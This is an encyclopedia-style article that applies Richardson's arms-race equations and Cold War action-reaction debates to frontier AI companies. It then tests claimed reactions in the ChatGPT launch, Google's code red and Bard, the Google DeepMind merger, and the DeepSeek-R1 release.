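# Competitive reactions among frontier AI companies

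## What action and reaction mean for companies, and how to tell a reaction from a plan

Competitive reactions among frontier AI companies are changes that one developer of advanced artificial intelligence makes to its plans because of what another has done or seems about to do. A company may bring a launch forward, spend less time on testing, raise more money or order more computing capacity, or it may hold back. Since late 2022, journalists, investors and the companies' own executives have described the industry as a race, which implies that each company would do less, or do it later, if the others were not there. This is hard to check because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that launched in March had always planned to or had hurried to do so.

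A frontier company trains AI models that are among the most capable of the day. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, whose Google DeepMind laboratory makes Gemini; and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, which makes Claude. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba do so in China.

These companies build a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns by predicting what comes next in large amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Both stages need specialised chips in large data centres. Spending on these lasting assets is called capital expenditure, while salaries and electricity are running costs. A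 data centre takes a year or more to build and a large pretraining run takes months, but an executive can change a price or a launch date in an afternoon. How fast a company could react therefore depends on what it is said to have changed.

### Richardson's equations

The idea of action and reaction comes from the study of arms races between states. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who also worked on the mathematics of weather, began to describe the causes of war in equations while he served with an ambulance unit in the First World War. The work reached a wide audience only in 1960, seven years after his death, with the book *Arms and Insecurity*. For most later analysts, according to Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, his two equations have organised thought about arms races much as supply and demand organise economists' thought about markets:

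dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Richardson's x and y are the armaments of two nations. For two companies, x is company A's effort and y is company B's, measured for instance as yearly spending on computing capacity. The left side, dx/dt, is the speed at which A's effort rises or falls, and three terms determine it. The term ky is A's reaction, where k is how strongly A responds to each unit of B's effort. The term −ax is drag. The more A already spends, the harder further growth becomes, because money, chips, electricity and engineers run short. The term g is a constant push that doesn't depend on B's effort. B's equation has the same form, with l for its reaction, b for its drag and h for its push.

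Richardson called g and h "grievances", meaning one nation's standing resentment of the other. A company can want more chips without resenting a rival, so for companies g is better read as the sum of the internal drivers, which are causes of a buildup that lie inside the party, such as customer demand, investors, technical momentum or a sense of mission. (Students of arms races call these domestic drivers when the party is a state.) Customers are outside the company, but their demand counts as internal here to the extent that the company would face it even without rivals. This reading is looser than Richardson's own. The equations allow such loose readings, which Smith regards as both a strength and a weakness. Even the drag term has been read in three ways, as exhaustion, as the speed of adjustment towards a desired level, and as bureaucratic inertia.

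Effort stops changing when both left sides equal zero. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* give the solution: A settles at (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and B at (lg + ah)/(ab − kl). The pair will return to that point after a disturbance only if ab is greater than kl, which means that drag outweighs mutual reaction. With drag set at a = b = 1, the outcomes are these:

| Internal push (g = h) | Reaction (k = l) | Outcome |
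| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | Each company settles at 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | Each company settles at 2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | Each company settles at 10 |
| 0 | 0.5 | Spending dies away |
| 0 | 1.2 | Spending grows without limit |

With a push of 1, a reaction of 0.5 doubles what each company spends, from 1 to 2. Without the push, spending would fall to zero even with the reaction still in place, because reaction can raise a level of effort but can't sustain it alone. Rivalry therefore accounts for half of the spending, in the sense that half would vanish without it, and the internal drivers account for all of it in the same sense. Because these shares add up to more than the whole, "what percentage of the race is due to rivalry?" is a bad question.

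The last line of the table is the exception. At 1.2, reaction is stronger than drag, so the companies' reactions to each other keep escalating the rivalry. Even then, one company has to move first, because two companies that start at exactly zero with no internal push stay at zero.

An internal driver at one company can also affect the other through the reaction terms. Suppose both companies sit at 2, with reactions of 0.5, and B's customers want more, so that h rises from 1 to 2. B climbs to about 3.3 and A to about 2.7. A's whole increase is a reaction, since nothing has changed inside A, but B's customers caused the increases at both companies.

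Adding companies can make a stable race unstable. Smith notes that among three countries, each pair may be stable while the trio is not. In the company version, with a drag of 1, a push of 1 and a reaction of 0.6 to each rival, two companies settle at 2.5 each. Three identical companies never settle, because each reacts to two rivals, and the combined reaction of 1.2 exceeds the drag. This is worrying for an industry with half a dozen serious contenders, although nobody has measured the real coefficients.

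Richardson also considered a version in which each side reacts to the gap between the two, y − x, instead of to the other's level. Two equal companies with a push of 1 each settle at 1 however strong the reaction, because there is no gap between them. If B's push is 2 and A's is 1, a gap reaction of 0.5 moves B from 2 down to 1.75 and A from 1 up to 1.25, so the total stays at 3. This version is always stable. According to *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, Richardson judged it inadequate as a description of nations because arms races do occur, though he had no doubt that such rivalry had some effect. Companies could plausibly react this way. A firm that reacts only to being behind will produce dramatic episodes of catching up but may add little to the industry's long-run spending.

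Richardson remarked that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He tested them on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Their combined budgets rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted the yearly increase against the total, the four points fell close to a straight line, with a slope implying that reaction exceeded drag by about 0.73 a year, which is the runaway case. The fit is good but rests on only four points, and Smith explains that exponential growth on both sides may equally come from processes inside each country, such as a military industry that enlarges itself, or from both countries arming against a third. Most later surveys found limited evidence of stable equations of Richardson's type. Data for India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997 looked more promising,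 but the pattern seemed to break down at about the time both went nuclear.

### McNamara, Wohlstetter and the case for internal drivers

The best-known political statement of the idea came from Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, in a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. Michael Krepon quotes the main passages in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) and considers McNamara's statement the best definition of the phenomenon. McNamara held that actions on either side, "or even realistically potential actions", necessarily trigger reactions on the other. The U.S. Department of Defense's *18 September 1967* (1967) records his example of missile defence. If the United States built a heavy defensive system across the country, he argued, the Soviet Union would have a strong motive to enlarge its offensive forces until they cancelled the advantage. Both sides would then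 have spent heavily on weapons and ended roughly where they began.

Caution contributed to the cycle of action and reaction. McNamara (1967) said in the *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* that security depends on assuming "a worst plausible case" about an opponent's capabilities and intentions. If two planners both follow that rule, each will prepare for a rival somewhat stronger than the real one.

But the speech also contained the rival explanation, that internal pressures can drive an arms buildup. McNamara spoke of a "mad momentum" intrinsic to new nuclear weaponry. Once a weapon works, he said, pressure to buy it comes from many directions, out of proportion to any prudent need. Nearly five years earlier, according to the transcript that Arms Control Wonk reproduces, he had advised President Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces, double it and buy that. This rule of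 thumb was not a response to any particular Soviet move.

Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist, made the sharpest attack on McNamara's view. In "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?" (1974), he pointed out that American missile numbers had levelled off while Soviet numbers climbed past them, and he rejected "talk of a 'race' between parties moving in quite different directions" (quoted in Costlow, Peters and Balzer, *A Misleading Metaphor*, 2023). In a 1976 essay, reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), he tested the belief that exaggerated fear had driven the American buildup. He compared 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers, which Secretaries of Defense had given Congress from 1962 onwards, with what the Soviet Union later deployed. The middle of the forecast range exceeded the actual number in only two of the 51 cases, and the high end reached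 it in only nine, so American planners in those years were not acting on a habit of overestimating the enemy.

Wohlstetter also objected that "action-reaction language is vague enough to rationalize events after the fact". If both sides build, a proponent can say that one provoked the other, and if only one builds, that the other must have decided an answer was futile. Because the theory fits both outcomes, it explains neither. But Wohlstetter's count covers only one government's forecasts over roughly a decade, so it shows less than he sometimes claimed. It refutes one mechanism, inflated threat estimates, without showing that the two powers ignored each other. Krepon answers that Washington and Moscow always competed, though not always in lockstep, and that Wohlstetter's real grievance was that the United States was not competing hard enough.

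*The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) cites a 1995 study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which concluded that the Soviet Union did respond to American advances in the quality of weapons. But the quantity it produced came mainly from the needs of its own defence industry, where managers wanted stable and continuous production. Harold Brown, a later Secretary of Defense, said of the Soviet buildup, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Trachtenberg and colleagues have a stake in the argument, since they defend American nuclear modernisation against people who say it will start a new race. But they also quote the Pentagon's own history of the competition, finished in 1981, which found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and no general law of action and reaction, of Soviet design or of technological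 momentum.

Paying close attention to a rival does not prove that one is reacting to it. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, described each superpower as "almost desperately attentive" to the other's weapons programmes, but still agreed with Wohlstetter that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs. A company's executives may likewise read a rival's announcement closely without changing their plans.

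The simple picture of action and reaction leaves out cases in which one side's restraint leads the other to do more. Richard Perle, a defence official under President Reagan, gave Trachtenberg and colleagues an example from the Cold War. He said that McNamara's decision to stop at 1,000 Minuteman missile silos helped fuel the Soviet buildup, because it gave Soviet planners a fixed number of targets to design against. Action-reaction is therefore best defined broadly, as a pattern in which one party's move causes a rival to do more or less than it otherwise would.

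### Where companies differ from states

Unlike a government buying missiles, a frontier company earns revenue from what it builds, which changes the drag term in Richardson's equations. If each extra unit of computing capacity brings in enough revenue to pay for itself and for more capacity, the drag coefficient *a* shrinks and may even turn negative, and spending grows even if the company is not reacting to rivals. Investors can produce the same effect for a while by funding the company ahead of the revenue they expect. A steep rise in an AI company's capital expenditure is therefore weaker evidence of rivalry than a steep rise in a defence budget.

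Revenue also ties the companies to one another in a way that missiles do not tie states. Two companies may be after the same customer, and a better product at B can take away money that A was counting on. Rivalry then acts through A's accounts as well as through its executives' fears. Increasing returns make this worse for the model. Smith reports an argument by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that technologies with increasing returns to scale undermine Richardson's framework: several resting points become possible, and a leader's advantage may grow. (Economists have models of contests for a prize that deal with this more directly.)

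Companies can also leave the race by merging, which turns two equations into one, or by going bankrupt. Companies go bankrupt far more readily than great powers disappear. Richardson thought that runaway growth could lead to war; Smith observes that in principle it could lead to bankruptcy instead, which is the more natural outcome for a company. Fear of running out of money may make one company spend heavily to stay in contention and another stop.

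Companies are also subject to law. Courts enforce their contracts, regulators can block a product, and shareholders can sue over a false statement. Two governments could sign a treaty to slow down, but a similar agreement between companies can be legally risky because competition law is meant to keep rivals from colluding. Legal duties also make companies easier to study than Soviet planners were at the time, because listed companies must publish accounts and lawsuits sometimes reveal internal messages.

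### Four tests

Two launches close together are poor evidence of a reaction, though they are the evidence people offer most often. If five companies each made ten notable announcements a year, scattered at random over 250 working days, any two of them would announce something on the same day 0.4 times a year on average. Five companies make ten pairs, so about four same-day coincidences would occur each year without any company reacting to another. Real announcements are not random, and common causes make coincidences even more frequent. Companies buy new chips from the same suppliers at about the same time, their researchers read the same papers, and they all avoid the same holidays. This is the same problem as Smith's example of two countries arming against a third.

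Each case therefore has to face four tests.

The first test is the order and speed of events, because it is the easiest to apply. A supposed reaction must come after the company learned of the rival's move, which may be before the public date if news leaked. It must also be something the company could have done in the time available. For example, a new price two days after a rival's launch may be a reaction, but a company cannot develop a new model that quickly, though it might choose the release date in reaction. The test misses reactions to launches that a company merely expects, which McNamara's phrase about "potential actions" covers, because those reactions come before the launch.

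A changed plan is stronger evidence of a reaction. Showing one requires a record of what the company intended before its rival moved, such as a roadmap, budget, promised date or staff assignment, and a visible departure from it. Public plans are an imperfect substitute for internal ones, because companies announce dates loosely and miss them for ordinary technical reasons.

A record of motive shows why the plan changed. The best sources are messages and memos that people wrote to colleagues at the time, because executives speaking in public have reasons to exaggerate or play down a rival's influence. They can talk up a dangerous rival to rouse staff, reassure investors or win help from a government, but if they have just rushed out a product, they will prefer to say that it was ready. Even a sincere motive may not affect a decision, since a chief executive may want to beat a competitor but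 approve the same budget that customer demand would have justified.

The hardest test, and the one that defines a reaction, is whether the company would probably have acted differently without the rival's move. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so an analyst has to compare the company's actions with its own trend before the event, its earlier forecasts, or the actions of similar companies that the rival's move did not threaten. Brown made a rough comparison of this type in his remark about Soviet building, when he compared years of American growth with years of American cuts and found no difference in the response. Often, a company's behaviour will be only partly a reaction. For example, a rival's launch might lead a company to release a product six weeks early without changing its planned capital expenditure for the following year.

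## ChatGPT and Google's code red, 2022 to 2023

Most accounts of the AI race start on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot built on a large language model (a model trained mainly on text). Google soon moved staff onto competing products, and in February 2023 it announced its own chatbot. In these accounts, Google was reacting to OpenAI. In June 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had itself been reacting to Anthropic. The evidence for Google's reaction is much better than the evidence for OpenAI's, so the two claims need to be checked separately.

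### Thirteen days in November

According to four people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters, OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product, and the company released ChatGPT two weeks later. The sources' account appears in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026). They spoke three and a half years after the event, while the two companies were racing each other to list their shares, so they may have overstated the rivalry's role.

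A New York Times article from early February 2023, much closer to the events, supports the claim that ChatGPT was rushed out, but it names no particular rival. According to the article, which Khaleej Times reprinted, OpenAI had spent 2022 working towards GPT-4, its next large model. Three people with knowledge of the company said it planned to release GPT-4 early in 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. Then in mid-November an executive told staff to release a free chatbot in two weeks, under the name "Chat with GPT-3.5". Some executives worried that rivals would upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was out. They also thought that releasing an older model would bring in feedback for improving the new one. Employees updated an unreleased chatbot and released it 13 days later.

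Forbes, quoted in Willison (2025), gave a different explanation that same month. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told the magazine that "none of us were that enamored by it". In the autumn, Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot to work on tools for particular fields. They revived it in November, after those tools had failed to catch on inside the company and while Stable Diffusion, another firm's image generator, was causing a stir in the industry. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, later told CNBC that the executive team had spent an entire meeting, weeks before the launch, debating whether to release ChatGPT. The company was short of chips and saw itself mainly as a maker of tools for developers and businesses. According to OODA Loop's summary of the interview, Altman strongly favoured "just trying it".

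These versions can be reconciled. Altman may already have wanted to release a chatbot, met resistance, and used the news about Anthropic to end the argument. This is a guess, but it would explain how a decision that took up a whole meeting could also look like an immediate order. If so, the news about Anthropic was the deciding factor, but OpenAI also had other reasons for the release.

The change of plan is the best-supported part of the story. The Times and Forbes both describe a reversal in November, though they disagree about what OpenAI reversed. The thirteen-day timeline is also plausible, because that is long enough to update an existing chatbot and put it online. It is far too short to train a new model, so whatever OpenAI heard about Anthropic can only have affected when and how it launched, not the technology.

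The case is weaker on motive. The Times's sources mentioned both rivals in general and the wish for feedback, and only the Reuters sources name Anthropic. Sworn testimony bears more on haste than on motive. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, the former board member Shivon Zilis testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. The board may have heard nothing because the launch was rushed, or because a demonstration of an old model seemed too minor to bring to it.

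OpenAI had planned to release its chatbots alongside GPT-4, which came out on 14 March 2023. Had the company kept to that plan, the public would have gained access to them about three and a half months later than it did. This delay is unusually easy to estimate because OpenAI carried out part of the plan, but the estimate assumes that ChatGPT's success did not change GPT-4's release date, and it may have.

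Few people at OpenAI expected much from ChatGPT. Some employees pointed to two Meta models, BlenderBot, a chatbot that had flopped, and Galactica, which Meta withdrew after three days. Altman announced ChatGPT as an early demo. Two months later it had more than 30 million users, according to the Times's sources.

### Why Claude stayed inside Anthropic

OpenAI supposedly feared a product that Anthropic had decided not to launch. Anthropic, then a start-up of roughly 50 people, finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022, according to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile in TIME. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, chose to continue internal safety testing because he worried that a release would set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. NDTV reported that he gave the same reason on a podcast in February 2026, saying an early release could have pressed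 other companies to launch their own models without proper safety checks. Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023.

This decision also counts as action-reaction in the broad sense, because Anthropic did less than it could have because of what its rivals would probably do next. Amodei compared his position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory puzzle in which each of two prisoners gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stayed silent. A company that holds back alone gives up customers and fame, and the race may start anyway. Perrigo estimated that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told him that he suspected it was right but that "it's not totally clear-cut".

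Anthropic gave both explanations after ChatGPT's success, and its reputation rests on caution. As a firm of 50 people, it may also have had practical reasons to wait, such as a lack of chips to serve millions of users. Still, its claim of restraint is better supported than most, because it had a working chatbot months before ChatGPT came out and did not release it.

If the four people who spoke to Reuters are right, the restraint failed for a reason McNamara would have recognised. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company means to hold back a finished chatbot or launch it, so a competitor that plans for the worst plausible case will prepare for a launch.

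### What Google had, and why it kept it back

Google's position in November 2022 was stranger than Anthropic's. It had a chatbot, a vast audience and the researchers who had developed the technology at the heart of ChatGPT, but ordinary users still could not talk to its chatbot freely. Google had shown the chatbot, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), at its developer conference in May 2021, where it answered questions as if it were the planet Pluto. LaMDA became famous in the summer of 2022, when a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, wrongly claimed that it was sentient.

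At a Google staff meeting in early December, within days of ChatGPT's launch, a popular question from employees was whether the company had missed an opportunity, given how long it had had LaMDA. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the long-time head of its AI division, answered that Google had similar capabilities but stood to lose more from mistakes, because people have to trust the answers it gives them. Newsio (2022) carries CNBC's report of the exchange.

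Google also had a financial reason for caution. Advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue, and Grant and Metz, who broke the story of the code red in the New York Times that December, explained that a chatbot threatened this income. Google earns money when people click on the ads on a search page, and a person who gets a perfect answer in two sentences has little reason to click.

Both explanations were argued in court in the autumn of 2023, when the US Department of Justice took Google to trial for illegally protecting its monopoly in search. Prabhakar Raghavan, Google's head of search, testified that the company had thought it "not quite yet responsible" to release the technology to users, because of concerns about factuality and toxicity. Google was keeping it "behind the covers", he said, while gradually developing it. The government argued that Google had held back for fear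 of losing its monopoly, and that its later rapid release of AI tools proved they had been available all along. Alba and Nylen (2023), in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*, point out that the government needed to show harm to consumers, and that deliberate delay was one way to show it. Raghavan had an equally strong reason to attribute the delay to a sense of responsibility.

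Which side was right matters little for explaining Google's reaction. A company will reconsider when a rival launches, whether it was waiting out of conscience or to protect its advertising, because waiting no longer keeps chatbots away from the public or from the search business. But the timing is a problem for Google's account and not for the government's. Language models did not become reliably factual between November 2022 and February 2023, so if factuality was the obstacle, Google either lowered its standard or found a form of release cautious enough to meet it.

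The same court case brought out a 2019 email that helps explain how OpenAI became a threat to Google. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent the four-page message, headed "thoughts on OpenAI", to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates. He was "very, very worried" about competitors' progress in AI, above all Google's. Confino (2024) describes the exchange as the start of Microsoft's AI investment. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI that year, and concern about Google's lead in research thus helped to fund OpenAI. The email is better evidence of a reaction to competitors than anything available about ChatGPT's release date, because Scott wrote it privately to colleagues before the investment decision.

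### The code red

Grant and Metz reported, based on a memo and an audio recording from inside Google, that Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety (which deals with harmful content) and other departments to help develop and release AI products between then and a conference in May 2023. It assigned others to build image tools to match OpenAI's DALL-E. One executive called the effort make or break for the company.

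Further details came out in January. Tabahriti reported in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* that Google had asked its founders, who had long since left day-to-day management, to help with the response, and that the two had met executives to discuss strategy. CNBC, which had seen internal documents, described a project called Atlas in Google's cloud division as a "code red" effort to respond to ChatGPT. Employees were also testing "Apprentice Bard", a chatbot that gave detailed answers similar to ChatGPT's, and a version of the search page built around questions and answers. Leaders had asked more staff for feedback in the preceding weeks. According to The Decoder, Bloomberg's sources understood the code red to mean that every Google service with more than a billion users had to include generative AI within months.

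Pichai disputed the label, saying "I did not issue a code red" in an interview at the end of March 2023, transcribed in Hard Fork's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023). He said other people had probably sent emails that used the words, and he confirmed most of the substance: he was asking teams to move with urgency, he had called the founders, and Brin was spending time with the engineers. His denial did not cover the reassignments.

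The interviewers also asked about a "green lane", a fast track that Google had reportedly created for reviewing new AI products. Pichai answered that big companies create bottlenecks and that he was removing bureaucracy, not safety work. Both claims may be true, but if a company moves Trust and Safety staff to product launches and speeds up its reviews in the same winter, outsiders have reason to wonder whether each product got as much scrutiny as it would have a year earlier.

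The best evidence that Google changed its plans is that OpenAI seems to have figured little in Pichai's public thinking before ChatGPT's release. When asked in September 2022 who Google's competitors were, he listed Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and TikTok, among others, but not OpenAI. In March 2023 he told the Hard Fork podcast that the technology was no surprise, because Google had followed OpenAI's earlier models and knew how good its researchers were. He said users' enthusiasm was more surprising, because Google had paid more attention to how such models go wrong. If that is accurate, Google reacted less to what OpenAI could build than to learning that people would tolerate a chatbot that made things up.

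The fear may have been excessive. In September 2025 Amit Mehta, the judge in the search case, wrote that no witness at the 2023 trial had testified that generative AI posed a near-term threat to general search engines. According to MLex, Google's AI-written search summaries may even have strengthened its position, with queries in the United States up by 1.5 to 2%. But even a mistaken fear can cause a real reaction, and the witnesses testified ten months after the code red, when Google already had its own chatbots.

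### Bard, Bing and a disputed date

Google announced Bard, a chatbot running on a light version of LaMDA, on Monday 6 February 2023, and opened it to a small group of testers. On Tuesday Microsoft presented a new version of Bing, its search engine, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Nadella called Google the 800-pound gorilla of search and hoped to make it come out and dance, so Microsoft at least was trying to provoke a reaction. (Pichai's reply was that Nadella had put it that way so that journalists would ask him about it.)

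On Wednesday reporters noticed an error in Google's advertisement for Bard. The chatbot had credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost more than 7% of its stock market value that day, or about $100 billion. No one can say how much of the fall was due to the error, because investors were also reacting to Microsoft's presentation and a thin Google event in Paris that morning. Google employees complained that the launch was rushed and botched. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, said the following week that Google had hesitated because it "didn't think it was really ready for a product yet", according to Business Insider, which cited CNBC.

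Google may have unveiled Bard on a Monday in February 2023 because Microsoft had an event the next day, but the timing is the only evidence for this. Pichai had told investors the week before that people would be able to use Google's language models "very soon", so Google already had something close to ready. Fortune (2023) presented Bard as Google's answer to OpenAI, not to Bing. ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered* says it "is unknown" whether the unveiling followed Bard's original timeline or came early because of ChatGPT, though reports had speculated about a release in May.

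The case that ChatGPT brought Bard forward by weeks or months is much stronger. All the evidence of an existing timetable, including the promise to investors and the internal testing, dates from after 30 November. In the 18 months before that, Google had demonstrated and improved LaMDA but kept it from general use. Google then announced a chatbot after 68 days and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain six weeks later. The Justice Department tied the change to Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Microsoft's plans for Bing, but the order of events fits ChatGPT better, because Grant and Metz reported the code red in December and Microsoft announced its new investment in January.

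At a conference in October 2025, Pichai said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". According to NDTV, he said that it still had many problems and that people would not have accepted such a product from Google. Pichai has an interest in making Google look less slow than it seemed, but his estimate is close to the one for OpenAI. If both are right, rivalry brought forward the launches of both chatbots by months rather than years.

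Google remained somewhat cautious. Pichai called Bard a "souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars and said that Google had deliberately held back its more capable models until it was sure it could handle them. The Decoder's *Google Bard gets logic update and more capable language models* notes that small models are also cheaper to run for hundreds of millions of people. Reviewers found Bard weaker than ChatGPT, and within about ten days of opening it to the public, Google was moving it to a stronger model. In the same weeks, Pichai was asked about an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He questioned what a pause at Google would mean "if others aren't doing that" and said that a pause could not work without governments.

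### Google DeepMind and Gemini

Google then reorganised its AI research, a change that was harder to undo than a new launch date. The company had two leading AI laboratories: Google Brain, which had grown up inside the company, and DeepMind, a London firm it had bought in 2014. They had separate leaders and research programmes, and each trained its own large language models. On 20 April 2023 Pichai announced that Google would merge them as Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, and said the combined unit would significantly speed up the company's progress. Its first big project was Gemini, a family of models that handle images and sound as well as text. Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023 and renamed Bard Gemini two months later.

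Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain less than five months after ChatGPT's release. DeepMind's leaders had spent years seeking more independence from Google, in talks that ended without success in 2021, so the merger reversed the lab's direction. The timing and the change of plan make it look like a reaction to ChatGPT. The motive is less clear, because Pichai's public reason, faster progress, is consistent with either fear of OpenAI or a wish to end the waste of running two labs.

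Training rival models in two laboratories under one owner was wasteful, and it would have become hard to justify even without OpenAI, because each generation of language models needed many more chips than the last. Google would probably have pooled its chips and researchers at some point. ChatGPT was a major reason it did so in the spring of 2023, while its staff were still working through the code red.

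This looks like a lasting escalation rather than just catching up, because Google's merged laboratory kept improving its models after it had drawn level. By December 2025, Gemini had improved enough for Altman to declare a code red at OpenAI, Fortune (2025) reported.

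## DeepSeek-R1 and the responses in the United States and China, January 2025

Two years after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI was ahead of its competitors. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's best public model at mathematics and programming for a small fraction of the price. A week later Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, lost nearly 17% of its stock market value in a day. OpenAI and Alibaba launched new products within days. Some of what followed was a reaction to DeepSeek, but the largest projects, in money and in engineering, were under way before R1 came out, although journalists described much of the activity as a reaction.

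### What R1 was and what it cost

R1 is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had launched o1, the first well-known model of this kind, in September 2024 without revealing how it had trained it. DeepSeek published its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from V3-Base, a general model it had pretrained in 2024, and applied reinforcement learning to questions with checkable answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program scored them, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against a set of tests. Training then depended on how each answer compared with its group:

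advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely, so nobody has to write solutions for the model to copy. R1-Zero, an early version that learned reasoning this way alone, went from solving 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, to 77.9%. It also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and DeepSeek added more training stages to produce the more readable R1.

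R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, against 79.2% for o1, though o1 scored clearly higher on graduate-level science questions and factual recall. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $60 per million output tokens for o1, while DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19 for R1, about 1/27 as much. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which let anyone download it, alter it and sell services based on it (DeepSeek, 2025).

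The widely reported cost of about $5.6 million was for V3, not R1. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. A later version of the R1 paper says the additional training that turned V3-Base into R1 cost $294,000, but investors did not have that figure in January 2025.

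DeepSeek disclosed in the V3 report that its training cost total excluded earlier research and trial experiments. The total also left out salaries and the purchase price of the chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated at the end of January that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on a much smaller open model from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates how much work a figure for the final run can miss. To choose a setting for one stage of training, the developers tried four candidates, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. These trials took almost 37,000 chip-hours, mostly on settings the developers discarded. DeepSeek reported 5,000 chip-hours for V3's post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at the end. The two developers may have used very different amounts of data, but such a small figure can hardly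 include discarded trials.

### Why investors reacted a week late

DeepSeek published V3's training cost on 26 December and released R1 on 20 January. American stock exchanges were closed on the 20th for a holiday, but that accounts for only one day of the delay in the market's reaction. Nvidia's shares ended that week higher than they had been before R1's release.

DeepSeek's popularity grew over the following weekend. By 27 January its phone app, launched on the 15th, had passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI* connects the sell-off to the chatbot's popularity, which seemed to undermine the assumption that better AI always needs more computing power. Investors could dismiss a company's own test scores more easily than an app that millions of people were using. ChatGPT's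 popularity had similarly surprised Google.

The fall on 27 January wiped $589 billion off Nvidia's value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*, the chip companies Arm and Broadcom and the cloud company Oracle each fell by more than 10%. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) reported that investors were asking whether capital expenditure could keep growing. In a statement, Nvidia praised R1 as an example of "test time scaling", the practice of using more computing power while a model answers. The company was pointing out that reasoning models need chips after training as well as during it.

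The stock market took a week to react to R1, but researchers at the companies could have reacted sooner. DeepSeek (2025) lists a preview called R1-Lite on 20 November 2024, two months before R1. A plan made before 20 January therefore can't be a response to R1, but it could still be a response to DeepSeek.

### What OpenAI brought forward

On the evening of 27 January, Sam Altman called R1 impressive, especially for the price. Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025) reproduces his post, which promised "much better models" and ended by announcing a reaction: "we will pull up some releases". Altman did not name the releases, so each later launch has to be checked against OpenAI's earlier plans to see whether it was moved up.

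OpenAI released o3-mini, a small and cheap reasoning model, on 31 January. When it announced the model on 20 December, Altman said it would launch "around the end of January", according to Quartz. On 17 January, three days before R1's release, he wrote that the model was finished and would be out in a couple of weeks, as Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* (2025) reported. OpenAI kept to this schedule, so R1 did not bring the launch forward.

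On 23 January, Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini too, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s ‘o3-mini’ is free for all users* reported. OpenAI had never given free users a reasoning model, and DeepSeek had begun offering R1 free three days earlier. The timing suggests a reaction, and a company can change its launch terms in three days. But OpenAI had offered small models to free users before, and Altman's post gave no reason for the decision, so OpenAI may have planned it all along.

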